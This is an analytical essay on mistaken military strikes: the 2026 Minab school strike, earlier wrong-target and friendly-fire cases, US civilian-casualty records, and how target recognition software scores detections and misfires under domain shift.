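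The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, although President Donald Trump has denied it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike on a building near the school. The US Navy uses Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. Within a week, the US military's first two damage assessments indicated that American forces were responsible, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

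A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out an errant missile and spillover from an attack on the base. Since the missile hit its intended target, the error must have come before launch.

Central Command planners had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch. The analyst's 2019 note about the changes never reached the official target database, and staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies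 heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

The planners' imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and the new entrance had appeared some three years earlier, so the age of the imagery would not fully explain the mistake. Carefully comparing that image with one from 2013 could have raised the question of why part of a naval base now had its own gate. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly argues that reviewers who looked at current images without comparing them with older ones had little reason to doubt the label.

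The software that planners used to develop targets also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's anonymous sources said that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon has not published its own account. If the sources are right, the software had flagged the weakness in the file, and commanders chose to attack without resolving it.

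Speed was a constraint. The targeting software suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. If a person needs an hour to compare one file with a recent image and a public map, 1,000 files would take 50 analysts 20 hours each. That is too much for one night, but manageable for a planned war. The military had built its list of targets in Iran over decades, Albergotti reports, and it could have checked the oldest entries first. American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder could not establish whether anyone asked for it at Minab.

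Most of the people who might have insisted on more checking were gone. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists.

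Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he was still there. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, years before the cuts, so the cuts didn't create the error. They did remove people whose job was to find errors like it, but it is unknown whether those people would have reached this entry in time.

### How many died at Minab, and what the Pentagon has released

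Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Much of the difference comes from two readings of an Iranian state media figure, which the Associated Press gives as 168 people in all and Cohen gives as 168 children and 14 adults. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 deaths.

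The count with the best public evidence comes from Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties. It spent months matching names, reconstructing family trees and linking children to parents who died with them. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Airwars (2026) also records at least 95 wounded.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike to the command in April. Cohen's sources said Central Command then restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, even though commanders still attacking targets in Iran could have learned from the interviews. The Pentagon also had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace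 that stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By early December, no release had been reported. The military had said little publicly, though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that its inquiry "correlated" the attack with an American missile, according to Shalev.

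The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Votel's remark after Kunduz is relevant here because the published accounts of Minab also describe a mistake. Lawyers have yet to settle when carelessness in checking a target can make such a mistake a crime. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike broke the law of war.

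### Did software choose the school?

The targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, other intelligence and planning tools, and can suggest and rank targets. It also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. Within days of the strike, people suspected that it was at fault.

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that analysts had probably put on the list long before. Reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. On this account, people had failed to notice changes in the images and missed public information about the school, which even appeared in a list of Iranian businesses.

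By September, Bloomberg had reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. That summary comes from Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), in a newsletter hostile to the administration, and the headline mentions only AI among these causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

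These accounts are compatible. People could have labeled the building as military years earlier, and software could then have proposed it as a target from the database. A person could have approved it without doing the checks that analysts used to do by hand. In that case the software passed on an old mistake quickly, and perhaps made it look freshly checked, rather than misreading an image of a school. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone treated Maven's recommendation as confirmation of the label, though the unreleased review may show this. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran.

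Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. That is plausible if the system has been set up to look for schools. A program could compare each target with public maps and flag any that appeared to be a school, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for such a check. But the software used in February did not prevent the error. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help if the program draws on sources outside the target database, but if it only rereads that database, it will again identify the site as a naval base.

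### Mosques, churches and stray shells

On the evening of 16 March 2017, American drones attacked a building in al-Jinah, a village in northern Syria, with missiles and a bomb, killing at least 38 people. The Pentagon said it had hit a meeting of al-Qaeda members and spared a mosque across the road, and it published an aerial photograph showing a small mosque still standing. Human Rights Watch interviewed witnesses, studied photographs and worked with architects who reconstructed the site. It concluded that the destroyed building was also a mosque, newer and larger, where people had come for a religious lecture and evening prayers.

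Brigadier General Paul Bontrager, who investigated for the US military, accepted in June that the building was part of a mosque complex and should have been on the no-strike list. He found that the officer who approved the attack had not known of the building's religious purpose. But Bontrager judged the strike lawful because he believed the al-Qaeda meeting was real. He counted only one probable civilian among about two dozen dead. A UN commission of inquiry later found that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

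The planners may have been falsely confident because they had already found the small mosque to avoid and so had less reason to look for another. With a correct entry, someone would have had to explain why a crowd at a mosque on a Thursday evening was a meeting of fighters. A call to somebody who knew the village might have produced another answer, though the entry alone would not have settled who was at the meeting.

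Attackers have also correctly identified a place of worship but been wrong about what was inside. In February 1944 Allied bombers destroyed the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy because commanders believed that German troops were using it. The US Army's official history later concluded that the Germans had not occupied the abbey before the bombing, which killed many of the civilians sheltering there. German troops moved into the ruins afterwards. Any no-strike list would have included the abbey, but the commanders also needed better evidence of whether the Germans were using it.

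A strike aimed at something else can also hit a place of worship. On 19 October 2023 an Israeli strike brought down a building in the compound of the Greek Orthodox church of Saint Porphyrius in Gaza City, where hundreds of displaced people were sheltering. Amnesty International counted 18 dead. Israel said it had attacked a Hamas command centre nearby. If that is true, the failure was in estimating the harm to the church or in deciding to accept it. The truck poses the same kind of risk to the sixty people in the village church.

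On 17 July 2025, a munition hit Holy Family, Gaza's only Catholic church, killing three people and injuring several others, including the parish priest. After an inquiry, the Israeli military said the munition had strayed off course by accident. Cardinal Pierbattista Pizzaballa, the Latin Patriarch of Jerusalem, questioned whether it was a mistake. Independent investigators would need the firing records and the wreckage to test the military's explanation, because a single hit could be a stray round, a deliberate shot or the result of a misidentified target.

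The no-strike list could still have protected the church from stray rounds, which a better image could not, by keeping inaccurate weapons at a distance. Suppose half of a mortar's rounds land within 100 metres of the aim point and the errors follow the usual bell curve. The share that lands more than R metres away is then 0.5 raised to the power (R/100)², which is one round in sixteen at 200 metres and about one in 500 at 300 metres. A crew that fired a hundred rounds at a target 200 metres from the church should therefore expect about six to land at least 200 metres off, though only some of those would fall towards the church.

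## Why people approve the wrong target, and how often

No armed force is known to publish a full count of the wrong targets it has attacked. The most detailed public record is a set of American files on air strikes in Iraq and Syria that the military compiled after reports of harm to civilians. The files give a rough idea of which errors kill people, but not of how often crews and staff catch an error in time. Three well-documented cases (a strike in Kabul in 2021, an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two US Navy jets in 2024) help explain why people miss such errors.

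### What the American casualty files show

The journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of civilian casualty reports, covering strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. She and the law professor Oona Hathaway analysed them in *Mistakes in War*. The military had accepted a little over 200 of the reports as "credible", meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians, and had rejected about 1,100. Hathaway and Khan looked for mistakes only in the accepted cases, so their count is probably too low. Khan also investigated the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen others for the New York Times.

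The article sorts the errors into five categories. Most of the shares come from the newspaper's analysis, which doesn't give every figure for every category:

| Error | Accepted incidents | Casualties in accepted incidents | Incidents at visited sites | Casualties at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% | – | 17% | nearly a third |
| Undetected civilians | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three quarters |
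| Secondary explosions | – | nearly a third | – | half |
| People entering after release | over half | 10% | – | – |
| Doubtful estimate of the harm | – | at least a quarter | – | – |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. For example, a US strike on two snipers on a roof in Mosul in March 2017 set off explosives inside the building, which collapsed and killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. The strike belongs in two categories because the military didn't know about the explosives or the civilians.

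The military's figures for misidentification differ greatly from the newspaper's, which may be because military assessors used video. A person who walks into the picture while a bomb is falling is easy to spot in a recording, but a family that a crew mistook for fighters looks much the same in the recording as it did to the crew. The visited sites may not be typical of the whole war, so 17 percent isn't a reliable overall rate either. But the gap suggests that military assessors often failed to recognise misidentification.

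Planners were also under pressure to keep estimates of civilian harm low. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in a strike that the US military had planned. The planners expected no civilian deaths and listed a shed as the nearest civilian object. Secondary explosions hit the district, where displaced families were living, and killed as many as 70 people. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the plan to get the estimate low enough for approval, and that this was standard practice in that war.

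In another case, planners noticed a danger to civilians but still went ahead. In March 2017 they were about to strike a house in Iraq where they believed fighters slept, when someone saw three children on the roof. They sent the file back for review. The next day the estimate of civilian deaths included the children, but the file now described the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify more civilian deaths without a higher commander's approval. The newspaper later found that twelve civilians had died, and found no evidence of an Islamic State target at the site.

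After a strike, assessors relied almost entirely on video that crews had recorded to see whether they had hit the target. The video often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show survivors leaving a collapsed building, and smoke could hide the ground. In more than 1,300 cases, Hathaway and Khan found one in which officials visited the site and one other in which they interviewed survivors or witnesses. In a case from Mosul, an assessor had a few seconds of video that showed no casualties and was about to reject the report. After several more requests, the full recording arrived and showed the blast hitting civilians. In the incidents it checked on the ground, the newspaper verified nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged.

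### Why the share is about half in Afghanistan

Misidentification accounted for about half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018). *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes the figure as a share of incidents, a slightly different measure. The work began in 2009, when CNA led a study of incidents for a US military lessons-learned organisation during the war. CNA later analysed data for a 2018 Joint Staff review, and its researchers have now examined about 2,000 incidents from several wars.

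The finding mattered because commanders had assumed that civilians died mainly when they were close to real targets. Between 2006 and 2008 they acted on that assumption, but incidents kept rising. Using a smaller bomb protects people near a real target but doesn't help a farmer whom a sniper has mistaken for a fighter.

Part of the gap between 4 percent and about half may be real, because the two figures come from different kinds of fighting. The Afghan data include shootings at checkpoints and by ground troops, while Khan's files cover air strikes. But mistakes were also easier to discover in Afghanistan. In the case of the girls cutting grass with sickles, the district police reported the casualties to the American unit within an hour. In another case, Afghan police standing with a sniper team realised that the man the snipers had just shot was a local farmer. Assessors who have only video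 may never learn who the dead were. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from this difference in how easily mistakes were discovered.

Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish two ways of misidentifying people. In a misperception, someone mistakes civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave. In a misassociation, someone attaches correct information about a real target to the wrong people, for example when a drone crew loses a suspect's car in traffic and starts following a similar one. A sharper image may correct a misperception but can leave a misassociation in place, because the crew may see the car clearly and still not realize it is the wrong one.

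### The missing count of strikes called off

To know how well human review works, an analyst would need to know how many errors it catches:

share caught = errors caught / (errors caught + errors carried out)

Suppose a force attacked 100 wrong targets in a year. If its crews and staff stopped another 25 such attacks, they caught 20 percent of the errors. If they stopped another 900, they caught 90 percent. Casualty files include only some of the 100 attacks and none of those that were stopped, so the public record fits either rate.

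Lewis and Ilachinski describe an error that a helicopter crew caught. The crew saw two people digging in a road that military forces often used, and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew didn't have to attack at once, so they moved to get another view and saw that the two were children. A decision not to attack causes no casualties, so it produces no casualty report. The abort near Mosul in 2017 became public because a commander told a reporter about it.

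Counting aborted strikes would not show how often reviewers catch wrong targets unless someone also found out who had been at each target, since some aborts spare civilians and others let a rocket launcher escape. CNA did track the share of strikes in Afghanistan that harmed civilians. In January 2011 it warned commanders that this rate was rising for several types of operation, and the rates fell again after headquarters made changes. Tracking the rate is useful for spotting a growing problem, but a fall could mean either that analysts were proposing fewer wrong targets or that reviewers were stopping more of them.

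The record of friendly fire is probably more complete, because a force knows when its own people are missing. CNA attributes 19 of the 109 US casualties (17 percent) in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war to friendly fire. Near misses can still easily go unrecorded. In 2024, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet and, minutes later, targeted another but didn't fire. The near miss is public only because the Navy investigated the shootdown.

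### Kabul, August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, an attack at the airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of a classified report. A strike cell in Qatar was tracking several vehicles at once, including a white Toyota Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, the aid worker who died in the strike. Intelligence seemed to link the car to suspicious places.

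The investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the car stopped at a suspected Islamic State location and that the watchers saw someone hand over a computer bag, which alarmed them because the airport bomber had used one. They also found it suspicious that someone loaded a package "gingerly", that the car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and that someone shut a gate behind it.

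A short calculation shows how ordinary acts can produce near-certainty. In probability theory, each new observation should change the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if he is an attacker / chance of the act if he is innocent)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance the car carried a bomb was 1 percent at first. The watchers then saw ten ordinary acts, such as shutting a gate, that an aid worker is as likely to do as an attacker. These acts should leave the chance at 1 percent. But if the watchers treated each act as twice as likely from an attacker, they would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and end up about 91 percent sure. Over eight hours of watching, they had many chances to repeat this small error.

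The same reasoning appears in Khan's files. Before a September 2015 strike killed four civilians in two homes in Mosul, watchers saw up to seven men outside, some of whom opened and closed a gate for cars, and took this as a sign of a guarded headquarters. They saw no weapons, but an assessor later wrote that this would not have seemed unusual, because Islamic State fighters avoided showing theirs. Seeing no weapons for a long time should still have counted at least slightly against the site being a headquarters, if seeing one would have counted as evidence for it.

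A careful look at the Kabul video shows a child in the compound two minutes before launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters, according to CBS News. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand cite three unnamed sources in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* who said the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car. The warning came after the launch, seconds before impact.

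The teams that supported the strike cell could add context only through a secure chat. According to Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*, Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might still not have prevented the strike. That seems right if everyone on the chat believed the same thing about the car. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said also recommended a cross-check in which somebody asks "what else could it be?"

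The military first said that a large second blast showed the car had carried explosives, but later judged that a propane tank was a more likely cause. In November 2016, a task force near Raqqa, Syria, made a similar error. It hit a truck that had left a suspected explosives factory, thought it saw secondary explosions, and got approval to strike three buildings at the factory. Analysts later concluded that there had been no secondary explosions and that the factory was more likely a cotton gin.

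### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed along a civilian air route and transmitted a civilian code, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes.

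The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark, whose crew had not defended it. The captain therefore had reason to fear ignoring a real attacker as well as firing on a harmless plane. He had about seven minutes between the airliner's takeoff and the launch of his missiles.

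One operator reported a military identification code. Investigators thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment aimed at the airport after the airliner flew on. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. An officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.

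Once the label "F-14" had spread through the control room, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, but the tapes show it climbing the whole time. Fogarty's report concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The large screens also left out altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small screen and compare it with an earlier reading.

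Later analysts have suggested another explanation for the reports of a descent. The ships' data network had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a different aircraft, which was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read an accurate altitude for that aircraft instead of the airliner's. In CNA's terms, this would be a misassociation.

The crew of the nearby frigate Sides could see that the aircraft was climbing. Their captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat. He was in a good position to correct the cruiser's error, but he later said he had supposed that its crew, with their better equipment, must know something he didn't.

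### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

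The Houthis had attacked the strike group that night, sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. They also wrongly believed that two systems for recognising friendly aircraft were working properly: Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening.

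A new shift had come on duty while the jets were returning, and nobody had told it that IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). The fault made a missing answer weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a working system gets an answer from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft, and a cruise missile never answers. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a faulty system gets an answer from only half of the friendly aircraft, silence is only twice as likely from a missile. Because the operators didn't know about the fault, they could have reasoned sensibly from what they saw and still been badly wrong.

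The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that the radar plane overhead also had problems. A software fault, which the Navy then found on other ships, caused part of the IFF trouble. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system.

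The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and had rejoined the carrier about three days before it. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence, but its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Planners did not send the air defence briefing to all the units involved. One official complained that the group's joint training had consisted of working down a list, with no time to repeat anything that failed.

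The strike group's staff first realized something was wrong when their lawyer noticed that a supposed missile was marked as a friendly aircraft. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. Both launches happened within about a minute, so even a prompt order would probably have been too late for the first jet.

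The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and his team couldn't help him regain it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy mentioned a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which suggests that nobody challenged him firmly enough. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025.

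American forces have since made another such mistake. According to a preliminary Central Command finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

### Expectation, time and a shared picture

In all three cases people expected an attack, with good reason, and interpreted unclear evidence to fit that expectation. CNA describes two American A-10 pilots near Basra in 2003 who saw orange on a column of vehicles and wondered, correctly, whether it was a panel marking friendly forces. They asked their controller, who had wrong information and told them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked, killing a British soldier.

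Lack of time explains only some of these errors. It made correction very hard on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, but the watchers in Kabul had eight hours and still misidentified their target. Extra time helps if people use it to look for evidence against their belief, as the helicopter crew did when they moved to see the diggers from another side.

Adding reviewers helps less when they all depend on the same source. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 20 percent of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, they will both approve only 4 percent of those targets. But if 15 percent of wrong targets look convincing on video and both reviewers rely on that video, they will both approve at least 15 percent. The second reviewer would catch more errors by using a different sensor, calling someone near the target, or deciding without knowing what the first reviewer concluded.

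Objections often came too late, but even an early one could fail to stop a strike. In March 2016, planners were considering a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of Mosul, where video showed ten children playing. They classed the children as passers-by and planned to bomb at night. At the meeting to approve the target, one participant objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound, given local customs about where children may play. Nobody had to answer her objection before the attack, and the strike went ahead. The New York Times found that it had killed 21 members of a family.

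### CNA's case for controlling the whole process

Larry Lewis's 2018 report for CNA contributed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where many participants wanted a person to control the final decision to fire. Lewis argues that this puts too much weight on a decision that people often get wrong. He would spread human control over the whole process, including planning, surveillance, training and information sharing, and judge the result by how many mistaken attacks it prevents.

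His best evidence is the improvement in Afghanistan after 2009. Commanders there began making some of the hardest judgements earlier. They established the pattern of life in an area and placed snipers in advance so that troops under fire would need air strikes less often. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year. Harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it, so less fighting doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. Still, several things changed at once, and the public figures don't show how much each one contributed.

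Lewis also cites a comparison between drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. Drones had good cameras and small weapons, yet their rate of incidents that harmed civilians was ten times higher. He blames a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. The comparison covers one period of one war, and without the underlying data, outsiders can't check whether the drones had harder missions.

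In February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours while image analysts elsewhere studied the same video. The analysts reported seeing children, but they could reach the American troops on the ground only through the drone crew, and the troops never learned of the report. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. A careful person could still have approved the attack, because the most important fact was missing.

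The Gettysburg case fits Lewis's argument well. A working IFF system, a warning about the fault or a shared plan for the returning jets could each have prevented the shootdown before anyone had to decide whether to fire. The errors at Kunduz and Minab also began well before the final decision. The Vincennes case fits the argument less well. Better displays would have helped, but the correct altitude was already available in the room, and a last check of whether it was rising could have saved the airliner.

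Kabul is the hardest case for the argument for human control. People were in control throughout the eight hours of surveillance, and the process made them more confident in a false belief. More control at earlier stages would have helped only if someone had been free to question whether the intelligence referred to that car. If the CIA's warning had come a minute earlier, the final decision might have saved the family.

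Casualty cases also give a biased picture of the final decision, because they include only attacks that nobody stopped. They make the person who could have stopped the attack look unreliable, however many other attacks people stopped. CNA's cases show that a person at the trigger is not enough to prevent civilian casualties, but they don't show that a force could remove that person without killing more civilians. The missing count of aborted strikes would help settle this.

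## How software recognises targets, and how often it is wrong

Automatic target recognition software finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. Its errors are easier to count than those of human analysts, because engineers can run it on thousands of images whose contents they already know and check which targets it misses and which objects it wrongly flags. In these tests, the same software can be almost perfect on images like those it learned from and wrong most of the time on others. Most public results come from universities and research institutes, because armed forces publish little about the software they use.

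### From labelled images to an alert

In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed what Zhou and colleagues call a classical design for software that recognises targets in radar images. The software first discards the parts of a scene that obviously contain no target. It then separates targets from clutter in what is left, and finally decides what kind of target each one is. Many modern systems do all three steps in one pass with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers.

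To train the network, people draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and label it, for example as a tank or a pickup. The network produces its own boxes and labels for the same images, which are useless at first. A training program measures how much these differ from the human boxes and labels, adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. YOLOatr, the infrared detector built by Safdar and colleagues, has about seven million of these numbers, and its training went through the images 100 times.

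After training, the numbers stay fixed. Given an image of the truck beside the church, the network might draw a box around the truck with a score of 0.95 for "rocket launcher", a nearly identical box with a score of 0.90, and a box around a warm chimney with a score of 0.30. The software drops the duplicate and compares the remaining scores with a threshold that its engineers or users chose. With a threshold of 0.5, only the truck triggers an alert. A lower threshold would catch more real targets but produce more false alarms.

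Researchers describe this trade-off with two measures. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. Average precision combines the two by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over all classes, so an mAP of 50 percent doesn't mean that the software found half of the targets.

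A box also has to be in the right place to count as correct. The usual test divides the area where the software's box and the human-drawn box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. Safdar and colleagues required a result of at least 0.5. Other researchers average the scores at 0.5 and at stricter thresholds, which lowers the mAP, so scores from different studies are seldom comparable.

### What a score of 0.95 means

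A score of 0.95 looks like a 95 percent chance of being right, but it is only the output of a formula. Many classifiers give each class a raw score, z, and convert the raw scores into numbers that add up to 1:

score for class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier has three classes (rocket launcher, tank and armoured carrier) and gives a real launcher raw scores of 5, 2 and 0. The final score for "launcher" is exp(5) divided by the sum of exp(5), exp(2) and exp(0), which is roughly 148 / (148 + 7 + 1), or about 0.95.

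Suppose the image shows a combine harvester, which doesn't look much like any of the three. Its raw scores might be 2, −1 and −3, each three points lower than before. The formula depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so the harvester is also classified as a rocket launcher with a score of 0.95. The classifier has no "none of these" option, so even an unfamiliar object gets one of the three labels.

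Many detectors reduce this problem by scoring each class separately or by adding a "background" class, so that every target class can get a low score. This works well for a bare field or a hedge. But a farmer's truck loaded with irrigation pipe looks much more like a launcher than like a field. The detector may still give "launcher" a high score unless its training images included such trucks under a separate label.

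Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so about 95 percent of alerts with scores near 0.95 should be correct. Training tends to push scores higher than that. A common training rule gives the network a penalty of −ln(p), where p is its score for the correct class. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.051 to 0.010, so training keeps raising scores on images that the network already classifies correctly. The network can end up giving nearly every image a score close to 1, including new images that it gets wrong.

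Engineers can correct for this by comparing the scores with how often the software is right on a fresh set of labelled images. If the scores are too high, dividing all the raw scores by two, for example, would lower the launcher's score from 0.95 to 0.77. The correction changes the score but not the label, and it may not hold for images unlike the fresh set.

A US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program showed how far a program's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021, according to Defense One. The program had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When testers gave it images from another sensor that looked almost straight down, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence score was about 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data. Raising the confidence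 threshold would have been a poor remedy, because the wrong answers had high scores too.

### Why two alerts in three can be wrong

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when real targets are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 objects around the village, of which 10 are real targets. It finds 95 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the other 990 objects. On average, that gives 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones, so about two alerts in three are wrong, even though the software classifies 98 percent of the objects correctly.

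The result depends heavily on how common targets are. With the same software:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

A test range full of tanks is like the first row, and a farming district with a few hidden launchers is more like the last two. A manufacturer could truthfully report that 98 percent of alerts on the range were right, even though most alerts in the district would be false.

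The same effect can make a calibrated score wrong. If engineers calibrated the software on images in which half of the objects were targets, a score of 0.95 on those images means odds of 19 to 1 that the object is a target. If only one object in a hundred is a target, the odds before the software examines the image are 1 to 99. The same image evidence raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 percent.

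If 10 of 1,000 objects are launchers, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, without losing any detections, for nine in ten alerts to be correct. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but usually loses some detections. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent and the detection rate to 80 percent, the software would give 8 true alerts and about 5 false ones, and would miss 2 launchers.

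With video, the software can also require the same answer in several frames before it raises an alert. This removes false alarms caused by random noise, but not those caused by something like a sun-heated boulder that looks like a truck in every frame.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar images

Domain shift is a difference between the conditions software was trained on and those it is used in. Researchers measure its effect by testing a detector on images similar to its training images, then on images taken at another distance, in another place or with another camera.

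Safdar and colleagues tested YOLOatr on thermal videos that a US Army laboratory had made in a desert. The vehicles drove in circles, by day and by night, 1 to 5 km from the camera. The researchers used four of the vehicles: a T-72 tank, another armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. After training on images from 1 to 2.5 km, YOLOatr reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 99.6 percent on other images from those distances. At 3 km, a distance not in its training images, it reached 37.7 percent.

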